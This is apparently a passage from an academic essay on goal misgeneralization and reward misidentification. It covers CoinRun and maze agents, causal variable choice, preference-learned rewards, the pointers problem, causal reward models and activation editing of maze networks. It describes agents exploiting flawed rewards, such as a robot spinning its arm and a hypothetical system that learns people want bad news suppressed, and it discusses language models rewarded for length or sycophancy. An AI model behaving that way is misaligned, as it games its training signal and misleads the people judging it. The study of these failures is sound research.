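The position of the goal object is the common cause that the confounding model requires. It determines where the yellow patch and the diagonal appear, so the two always appear together, in a new place in every maze. But it ties both features to the reward in the same way, so swapping the labels "yellow patch" and "diagonal" leaves the graph unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the graph which feature is the proxy and which belongs to the intended goal. The CoinRun graph isn't symmetric in this way, because touching the coin earns the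 reward and touching the wall doesn't.

The designers could have broken the symmetry with a different reward rule. If the program had inspected the picture of whatever the agent touched and rewarded diagonals of any colour, shape would have been a cause of reward and colour a confounded proxy, as in the model. Every training episode would still have gone exactly as it did.

The test also differs from the one in CoinRun, where the training reward rule still applies after the coin is moved. An agent that reaches the end of the level without the coin has failed under that rule. In the maze, the original goal object is gone, so somebody has to decide how much reward the gem and the red line give. In a selection diagram, S would need an arrow into the reward as well as into the objects' appearance. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new environment,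 and whether the reward is low here depends on a rule that nobody needed during training.

### What makes something a causal variable?

Philosophers of science have discussed a more general version of this problem. In *The problem of variable choice*, James Woodward points out that many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions about the same system depending on which variables a researcher uses. He assumes that some choices are better than others and defends several criteria for making them. He takes an interventionist approach, which explains causation through what would happen under interventions.

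Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives Woodward's three conditions for an ideal intervention on X to find its effect on Y. The intervention must cut X off from its other causes, as the do-operator does. It must affect Y only through X, if at all, and it must be independent of anything else that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. Dong adds that the effect must be definite, and it can be indefinite even when every intervention is ideal.

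Total cholesterol, mentioned earlier with Key2Door, is the standard example of such a failure. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give invented numbers for its harmful part, LDL, and its protective part, HDL.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
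| Low | High | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, a doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium may produce a risk of 0.8 or 0.1, depending on how she does it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because it would give a single number for the particular drug or diet tested, with no sign that another drug might have the opposite effect.

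In the second version, both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 0.3, so the effect on heart disease is definite. But the total still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, whose probability is 0.2 or 0.9 depending only on HDL. Whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable therefore depends on which effect we are asking about.

Dong concludes that the misleading association between total cholesterol and heart disease comes from a poor choice of variable, not from confounding, and that no statistical adjustment will remove it. The remedy is to replace the total with its two parts.

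*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) takes the opposite approach and constructs causal variables from pixels. Suppose we want to know what in an image causes a person or a robot to behave in some way. Two images belong to the same class if the behaviour is equally probable when we intervene to show either one. The classes are the values of a new variable, which the paper calls the visual cause of the behaviour. It is a macro-variable because it summarises many smaller ones.

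*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) applies the idea to effects as well as causes. In a simulation with 10,000 images and the neural activity each produced, the procedure recovered the simulation's classes. Such experiments are expensive, but passive observation can replace many of them. According to the main theorem, as restated in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020), one can learn the causal classes from observational data except in a set of cases with measure zero, which roughly means that a randomly chosen case would never be one of them.

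In the maze, the method gives different results for the agent's behaviour and for the reward. If the effect of interest is the behaviour of one trained agent, the classes are definite but vary with the seed. For an agent that relied entirely on the green channel, a red line on a black background would be in the same class as an empty floor. (Whether the network contains a single feature that corresponds to such a class is a separate question.)

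If the effect is the reward, every possible picture of the goal object is in the same class, because changing the picture doesn't change the reward. So the method identifies neither "line" nor "yellow" as a cause of reward. Observing more of the training levels wouldn't help, since they contain only one picture of the goal object.

### Coins, lines and helpfulness

"Reach the coin" passes these tests easily in CoinRun. An experimenter could carry the agent to the coin or slide the coin under the agent, and the reward would be 10 either way. The goal passes partly because the test levels contain the same coin as the training levels. If Langosco and colleagues had replaced it with a silver coin and a gold ring, they would have had to explain what they meant by "coin".

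"Reach the line" is unambiguous as long as the only line in the maze is the goal object. Once there are others, it is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. An experimenter can make the agent reach a line by moving the agent to the goal object, which earns 10, or to a decorative line, which earns nothing. Some of Brown and Young's mazes contain such decorations, called distractors. With a red goal and a red distractor, "reach something red" would be ambiguous too.

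"Be helpful" has a further problem. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether their business plan is sound. We could make the answer more helpful by adding encouragement or by pointing out that the plan will lose money. The first change might raise the user's rating of the answer, and the second might raise the user's income. So far this resembles cholesterol, where one label covers parts with different effects.

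But unlike total cholesterol, helpfulness has no agreed definition. Dong discusses this second difficulty using the example of race. If people dispute what a concept covers, one person will take an intervention on it to mean changing three underlying variables, and another only two of them. More data won't settle who is right, because the dispute is about the concept.

### Letting the designers decide

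The best reply in defense of the confounding model is that designers can define the intended goal instead of having to find it in the code. They can state what counts as success under different interventions. For example, reaching the line could still count if someone repaints it but not if someone turns it into a gem. "The agent reaches a line" is then a variable with two clear values, regardless of what the game rewards.

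This reply has support in the literature. Dong regards the choice of variables as highly practical and dependent on the aim of the study. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) describes interventionism as having the practical purpose of defining causal concepts that help people reason about how they could manipulate things. If causal variables serve that purpose, it is legitimate to choose them to suit what one wants.

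With this reply, the model's first claim holds, at least for lines. However, the variable the reply supplies does not cause reward in the training environment, so the arrow from the intended goal to the reward is missing. Suppose two teams run the same code with the same seed, but one wants lines and the other wants yellow things. They get identical networks, and in the test both networks walk to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization for the first team and success for the second. Common causes in training cannot explain why only the first team failed, because both teams had the same training.

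Two teams could also disagree about the intended goal in CoinRun, but there the reward would match only one team's goal. A team that wanted the agent to reach the end of the level but rewarded it for touching a coin would have written the wrong reward. In the maze, both teams have written equally good rewards. Underspecification explains the agent's choice, together with whatever made this particular network rely on one feature rather than another.

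The designers must also define the goal before the test. If they could define it afterwards, they could count any behaviour as a success or a failure, and no case could count against the first claim. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, objects that interventionism, as Woodward originally presented it, lacks effective constraints on which variables to use. Without such constraints, "reach a line during training and a gem afterwards" would be as legitimate a goal as any other, and an agent that always took the gem would have achieved it perfectly.

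Finally, a definition covers only the situations that the designers thought of. This is a minor limitation in a maze. Brown and Young's 24 objects form 276 pairs, and a designer could mark which object should win in each pair in an afternoon. Nobody could write such a list for helpfulness. The designers could simplify the concept, for instance by defining a helpful answer as one that does what the user asked. But Dong warns that a simplified variable may no longer be the one people were interested in, and this definition would count carrying out a request based on a mistake as a success. Designers often ask people to judge the answers instead, so the goal comes to depend on judgements made outside the environment.

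## Rewards learned from preferences: a target outside the environment

In preference-based reward learning, people's judgements replace the reward rule that a programmer would otherwise write. A person sees two attempts at a task, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to give each example a score r that predicts these choices, usually through the formula

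P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for B predicts that the person will choose B 88% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent with these scores as its reward. Developers also train language models this way.

In CoinRun, anyone can find out what earns the reward by reading the code. When the reward is learned from preferences, what earns it depends on what the reward model learned from the comparisons, so both the reward model and the policy might rely on a proxy.

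### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of how learned rewards go wrong. It uses three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each simulation has a true reward function, which the researchers used in place of a human judge to produce 52,326 comparisons between attempts at the tasks, and later to grade the trained agents. The attempts came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in.

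The reward models predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly. The agents trained on them did badly.

| Task | Agent trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
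| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the agent that scored worse on the true reward scored better on the learned one. So the reinforcement learning had worked, and the problem was the learned reward.

In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. High joint speed was correlated with slightly higher reward in the examples, and by spinning, the agent reached speeds far outside their range. The reward model had learned to predict a judge's choices between attempts that this agent had not generated, and joint speed was weak but legitimate evidence for those predictions. The agent then set the joint speed itself, making the same mistake as the ice cream seller who sets the man's clothes.

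Tien and colleagues use the term "distractors" for inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint speed. Removing distractors from the reward model's input greatly improved the agent's performance in Reacher, and the agent did worse the more of them the researchers left in. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between the reward and one of its real causes. In most examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between them (positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, say) fell along with the actual distance. The agent moved the spoon behind the head, where the signed distance keeps falling while the actual distance grows. The examples rarely showed a spoon there, so they did little to distinguish the two measures, which is enough to explain the error without a common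 cause.

Tien and colleagues tried four kinds of error in the judge's choices. With two of them, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the agents did far worse. Hiding a cause of the reward from the reward model also made the agents perform worse. When the reward model for the feeding task couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it. An agent with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

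In the scratching task, the learned reward failed even with perfect comparisons, no distractors and every relevant input available. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. The simulation had a variable for the goal, but the network couldn't compute it from positions and forces.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies such failures in six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a sign of success, although an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. As in Frozen T-Maze, this correlation comes from the behaviour that produced the data. In the other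 three tasks, the correlation comes from the environment. For instance, most of the keys the agent has to fetch are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

Their remedy is to choose the comparisons more carefully. The method selects the recording whose rank would give the most information about the network's weights, and the judge then answers enough questions to place that recording in a single ranked list. Placing it in a list of 16 takes four or five questions but implies a comparison with all 16. On a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return over five random seeds from 8.70 to 17.65 and reduced the standard deviation from 12.83 to 1.97. On one task every method did poorly, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They found that the average depended mostly on how many of the five seeds produced a reward for the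 spurious goal. If that number depends on chance, the comparisons must have left the reward underspecified.

### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

The spinning robot had a wrong reward and pursued it very effectively, so it is not a case of goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it. In their cases, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it.

Tien and colleagues draw the same distinction, and their table can be used to check it. If an agent scores high on the learned reward and low on the true one, the fault is in the reward model. If a capable agent scores low on both in a new setting, it has probably learned a proxy for the learned reward. One system can have both faults, because an agent can misgeneralize from a faulty reward as easily as from a correct one.

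The confounding model covers both because it describes what a network learns from a training signal. The graph P ← C → G → reward keeps its shape if a judge's choice replaces the reward. In Reacher, the amount of random action mixed into each attempt is a plausible common cause, since it would affect both the joint speed and how close the arm came to the target.

The confounding model arguably fits reward models better than agents. Schulte and Poupart's argument that an agent's own actions are unconfounded doesn't apply to a reward model, because a reward model takes no actions. Like the imitator with the brake light, it learns from a fixed record of what others did.

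### The person in the graph

In these robot experiments a formula stood in for the judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw causal graphs for human judges of a language model. Simplified, the one that concerns confounding is:

- facts about the person → question → answers
- question and answers → judgement ← facts about the person

Facts about the person, such as their expertise and what they want from the system, affect both what they ask and how they judge the answers, so these facts confound the effect of an answer on the judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers.

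Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all users are experts. Experts prefer the more technical of two answers 80% of the time, other users prefer it 30% of the time, and experts write 90% of the specialised questions. In the recorded judgements on specialised questions, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75% of the time. If the developers gave these questions to users at random, it would win 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55% of the time. This is confounding in the strict sense, because expertise is a common cause of the exposure (the type of question) and the outcome (the preferred answer), and the reward model doesn't observe it.

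Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on a well-known two-part set of comparisons. In one part, the judges wrote ordinary requests and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the less harmful answer is labelled as preferred. The original data contain no judgements of how helpful the answers to provocations were. An extended version adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so the researchers could vary how often the judge's aim matched the type of request.

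When the two always matched, all three reward models got just under 55% of the mismatched comparisons right, barely better than guessing. All three improved as the training data included more mismatched examples. The best one had a separate output for each aim and an extra training objective that discouraged it from encoding the judge's aim in its internal representation. However, all three received the judge's aim as an input, and companies that collect preferences usually don't know it.

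### The pointers problem

The graph of the judge contains what people asked, what they saw and what they chose. It has no node for the intended goal, which usually concerns the world beyond what people see.

Wentworth (2020) states this difficulty most clearly in *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that human values depend on latent variables, which a person infers rather than observes. Someone who wants other people to be happy, including people they will never meet, cares about those people's actual happiness and not about their own estimate of it. But "happiness" is also a variable in that person's model of the world, and it may not correspond to anything outside the model. Wentworth gives the happiness of ghosts as an example of a variable with no counterpart. The pointers problem is to say what "correspond" means and to find which variables, if any, in the world or in an AI system's model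 of it correspond to the latent variables in a person's model.

One of his examples closely resembles preference learning. An AI system shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person notices the genocide and ranks the world low only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may infer that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

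A reconstructed graph of the example is a single chain:

genocide → news coverage → pictures → person's estimate → judgement

The intended goal is a variable here, since a genocide either takes place or doesn't. But the proxy, an absence of news coverage, lies on the causal path from the goal to the judgement rather than sharing a common cause with the goal, so suppressing the news would improve the ranking. This contradicts the confounding model's second claim, as the keys example did. It also makes "learn the true cause of reward" dangerous advice, because the nearest cause of the judgement is what the person believes.

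*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates several difficulties that are easy to confuse. In the genocide example, people can't evaluate a whole world, so we need an account of what they would say if they could. Another is that many different values fit the same choices. Demski thinks Wentworth's main concern is the mismatch between a person's concepts and those of the AI system.

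His example of a mismatch is depression. People speak of it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI system models all of these problems in detail and has no single variable for depression. It shouldn't adopt the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured, but if it uses people's cruder model instead of its own, it will help them poorly.

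Wentworth hopes for a way to match the variables of one model to those of another. Demski doubts that a good match always exists and proposes instead that people should have reason to believe the system's estimate of depression tracks the truth. They can believe this without understanding the system's model, just as a patient can trust a psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own. The standard refers to the true value because a system that aimed to match people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them. This seems to describe what people want, but they still have to decide what would make an estimate of depression more accurate when depression may not exist as a single thing.

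If a capable language model already accurately represents what people mean by "depression", that would help with finding the right variable, but training on people's judgements would still reward whatever produces favourable judgements.

Defining the goal worked for the yellow line, but it helps the confounding model much less here. If the designers define the goal in terms of what the judges see, they leave out what the judges care about. They could define it in terms of the world instead, but the training data doesn't record whether an answer achieved that goal.

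### Causal reward models for language models

Several groups have nevertheless used causal graphs to improve reward models for language models, often to correct for the effect of length. Judges tend to choose longer answers, so a language model trained on their choices may learn to pad its answers.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which designers name an attribute they consider irrelevant, such as length or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth). Ideally, the designers would compare each answer with a counterfactual version that differed only in this attribute, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is very hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. Instead, the designers group existing answers by length and penalise the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. Wang and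 colleagues report that the method reduced the effects of length, sycophancy and two other biases.

The penalty makes the scores independent of length, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete answers are rarely short. A reward model that rewarded completeness and ignored length would still give longer answers higher scores on average, so the penalty would push it to undervalue completeness.

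Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model to list the attributes that cause an answer to be good, such as factuality and relevance. A language model then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, since neither answer is relevant. This discourages the reward model from relying on other attributes, without anyone having to list them in advance.

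On RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, the method raised one model's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%, with a large gain on safety questions. In three of the six configurations Srivastava and colleagues tested, it did worse than an earlier method on difficult chat questions. The rewritten answers are only approximate counterfactuals, and the researchers acknowledge that changing one attribute can change others.

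In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) specify a single cause, the intent of the user's prompt, and assume that features such as verbosity are independent of it. They also train the reward model without counterfactual answers. A second network reconstructs a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone, and the reconstruction error measures how far the answer departs from the prompt. Adding this measure to the reward model's training raised its RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

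*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part, and reports rewards that are less sensitive to length and sycophancy. On mathematics problems, the paper's baseline reward models were markedly biased *against* long answers, so even the direction of length bias depends on the data.

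### Choosing the causes in advance

All of these methods depend on someone deciding before training, at least in part, what should count. Wang and colleagues rely on the designers' list of irrelevant attributes, Srivastava and colleagues on a language model's list of relevant ones, and Lu and colleagues on their own assumption about intent. If "length" replaced "factuality" on Srivastava and colleagues' list of causes, their method would produce longer and shorter versions of each answer and train the reward model to prefer the longer ones, and the causal graph wouldn't reveal the mistake.

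They are still useful, because it is hard to train a network to follow such a decision. Srivastava and colleagues tested their reward models on answers with rewordings, stray punctuation and irrelevant text, none of which they had specifically trained on, and one model beat an earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of change. This result is good evidence about the confounding model's third claim, which concerns what the network relies on. The RewardBench gains are weaker evidence about whether the chosen attributes are the right ones, since they measure agreement with other people's decisions about which answers are better.

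Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relation between the causal attributes and the true reward would stay the same if different people judged the answers. The medical experts are a counterexample if technical detail is one of the causal attributes.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preferences through targeted interventions, in which researchers control the features of the answers people compare. If two answers differed only in length and people preferred the longer one, length would be a cause of their judgement. Wang and colleagues' graph includes a direct arrow from the "spurious" attribute to the label. The part of the correlation that comes through this arrow therefore isn't spurious in the statistical sense, even though the designers would rather length didn't affect the judgement.

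An experiment can measure that effect but can't show whether a reward model should keep it. The answer may also depend on the task, since a good summary is usually more concise than a good story. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with harmful requests. A refusal strays from the prompt's intent, so their measure counted against the safe answer. They had to switch the measure off when the preferred answer strayed much further than the rejected one. They could recognise the error only because they already knew that refusing was right.

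## Inside the CoinRun and maze networks: whether there is one feature in use

The confounding model's third claim is that the trained network relies on the proxy. Bhoopchand and colleagues could test this on the sphere agent by reversing the partner's path and checking whether the agent still followed. Other researchers have tested the CoinRun and maze agents, partly by examining and editing the networks' internal activity. Their results are harder to interpret because "relies on" can mean several things and different parts of one network can depend on different features.

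### Changing, decoding and editing a feature

Someone who says that a network uses a feature, such as the position of a coin, may mean any of the following:

- When a researcher changes the feature in the input, the network's output changes.
- A researcher can decode the feature from the network's activations, the numbers that its units compute while processing an input. The usual tool is a probe, a small extra model that learns to predict the feature from the activations.
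- When a researcher edits the activations that encode the feature and leaves the input alone, the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Frozen T-Maze, the signal's colour was decodable from the trained agent's input at the end of the walk, but changing the colour no longer affected which goal the agent chose. Conversely, removing a yellow coin from the image might change a network's output just because the network responds to the amount of yellow, without any activations that encode a coin as such.

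In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a stricter standard for when an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Decoding shows only that the state carries the information. Editing the activations can also show that the system uses it, and can deliberately produce a misrepresentation, for instance by making the activations indicate a coin where the picture has none.

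### One network with two proxies

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent processes the image with a shared network that feeds two separate output heads, the policy (actor) and the value function (critic).

The researchers compared the values the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

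They then tested whether the actor moves toward states that the critic rates highly. They changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin lies in training. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. An actor that moved toward high values would have stopped just before the wall, or come back after passing through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic's proxy is the wall and the actor's proxy is moving right.

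Only the actor controls what the agent does after training, so under the behavioural definition the agent's proxy goal is to move right. This is an awkward proxy for the third claim, because the picture contains no object that an experimenter could change to test it. Mirroring the level would reverse the direction along with everything else.

Another limitation of the permeable wall is that training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it had no experience of what lies beyond it. The agent may have kept going because training never taught it to stop, rather than because it was seeking something further to the right.

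The invisible-coin baseline showed that the coin slightly affected the actor's actions. In the same agent, the coin had no measurable effect on the predicted value.

### Input tests depend on the contrast

Four reward rules fit every step of CoinRun training. Similarly, the critic could have followed any of the four rules below and made the same predictions throughout training. The rules' predictions differ once a researcher edits the pictures.

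| The critic gives a high value to | Coin removed at the end of the level | Coin added in the middle of the level |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Value falls | Value rises |
| The end of the level | No change | No change |
| Both together | Value falls | No change |
| Either one | No change | Value rises |

If the critic followed the "both together" rule, a researcher who removed coins at the end of the level would find that it relies on the coin, while one who added coins in the middle would find that it doesn't, even though both experiments were sound. Langosco and colleagues compared pictures with and without a coin at every stage of the level and found no effect, which fits only the rule about the end of the level.

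But the end of the level has several features, including a tall wall, its position on the screen and the lack of ground beyond it. An experimenter could separate these by deleting, shortening, recolouring or moving the wall, but training did not determine the critic's response to any of the resulting pictures. Deleting the wall also means painting something in its place, such as sky or more ground. If the critic's value estimate then fell, it might be because the wall was gone or because the new picture was unlike any the network had processed before.

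Some edits are more natural than others. A picture without a coin is ordinary, since most of a CoinRun level has no coin in view. A picture of the end of a level without a coin is unusual, but the game's own program can draw it. No edit can remove the problem completely, because any picture that separates two features that always appeared together in training is a new kind of picture.

Langosco and colleagues also used attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's value would respond to a tiny change in each pixel and don't require choosing an edit by hand. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The direction of the effects was often hard to understand. For example, buzzsaws, which are dangerous, sometimes appeared to raise the value. The researchers therefore considered only the size of the effects, and concluded that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, which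 might still matter somewhat. This method still involves a choice of contrast, because it measures the effect of a tiny change in one pixel, and no two real levels differ in only that way.

### Does the network represent the coin?

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suggesting that their CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

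They arrived at this while studying whether an agent could avoid goal misgeneralization by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and another on levels with randomly placed coins. The second acted as an expert and took over whenever the first asked for help. In one set of methods, the agent asked when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

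To find out how much better the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. One received the raw image, and the other received only the features from the second-to-last layer of the first agent's policy.

| Input to the deciding network | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
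| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The network given the raw image learned to call the expert when a coin appeared. The network given the agent's features tended to call the expert near ledges, which made sense because many of the coins in these levels lay on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the features contained no information about the coin.

This is a claim about decoding, and the evidence for it is indirect. The deciding network learned to earn reward, and it could have earned a lot by watching for ledges even if the features also contained the coin. A probe trained to predict the coin from the features would be a more direct test. The requests also weren't independent of the coin, since they were about twice as frequent without it, though the ledges might explain this. Information that doesn't help to choose an action has probably disappeared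 by the last layers of a network, so the coin could still be present in earlier layers. The experiment does support the conclusion that little usable information about the coin reached the part of the network that selects actions.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The best evidence about internal features comes from the cheese maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied a network with 3.5 million parameters, one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Each was trained with the cheese somewhere in a top right region of the maze, whose size ranged across the networks from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. The main network's region was 5 by 5, so it had to locate the cheese within that region during training, unlike the agent that had always found the cheese in the same corner.

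They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the region where it had been placed during training and the agent at some point had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so the network had not simply learned the wrong goal.

Someone who always guessed that the agent would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances as predictors was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the top right corner, many steps from the decision point, or far from that point in a straight line. The straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an optimal agent, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

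This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest. The distances are strongly correlated in the mazes, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. The agent had a more severe version of the same problem in training. The researchers kept the three distances whose estimated effects never changed sign over 2,000 random splits of the data. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the point of choice lowers the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the researchers are more cautious about its influence than about that of the number of steps.

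About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding the cheese's position, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze, and the replacement should make no difference when the two positions match.

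In 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze changed the agent's most likely action at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels affect behaviour through the cheese's position, but the 11% shows that they also affect it in some other way.

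The evidence was weaker when averaged across all the squares of 30 mazes. Swapping in activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88% on average, compared with 1.26% for activations from randomly chosen mazes. For 11 channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Mini and colleagues admit that this result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position, but note that an average over every square can hide large changes at a few important ones.

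### Redirecting the agent

If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, editing them should send the agent somewhere else. Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

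To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, chose each square in turn as the target, and calculated a score from the agent's probability of taking the right action at each of the t steps on the shortest path there:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. These scores are not success rates. An agent that takes the right action with probability 0.647 at each step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after detours. The edits raised the score at every distance from the agent's usual route to the corner, but squares far from that route remained hard to reach.

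Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains further mechanisms for seeking cheese that they didn't find. This is a problem for the idea that the network uses a single feature. The network encodes the cheese's position many times, and editing one encoding leaves the others indicating the old position.

The researchers also tried to change how strongly the agent pursued each goal. They computed the difference between the activations in a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted it while the agent was moving. Over 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the agent's tendency to turn towards the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it changed nothing.

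If the vectors controlled the strength of a desire, one would expect them to work in both directions. According to the researchers, subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the first. These results suggest that the researchers were editing something closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to a desire for it. The same may be true of the 11 channels. Mini and colleagues call them goal representations, but an agent that avoided cheese would need to encode the cheese's position too.

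Later layers presumably determine whether the agent goes towards the cheese or, when the cheese is far away, prefers the corner. The researchers describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on the context. One could also describe a single goal that weighs the nearness of the cheese against the attraction of the corner, and predict the same behaviour.

Either description is a problem for the confounding model, in which the network relies on a proxy instead of the intended goal, because this network depends on both. This makes sense given its training, where heading for the top right brought the agent close to the cheese and seeing the cheese could guide the last few steps. The networks trained with 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 regions had little or no need for those last steps, and they did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region.

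### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. One advantage over setting activations by hand is that the network itself produces the replacement values. Researchers use these interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, and the theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction.

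The idea is to treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models and to require that interventions on them have matching effects. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. As Geiger and colleagues define it, the algorithm abstracts the network if

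τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, editing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the edit and running the algorithm.

Their example is a task from animal psychology. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two answers.

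Write each object as 0 or 1, and consider a simplified version of their small network. It has four hidden units, which compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃),

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. The first two units are both 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't.

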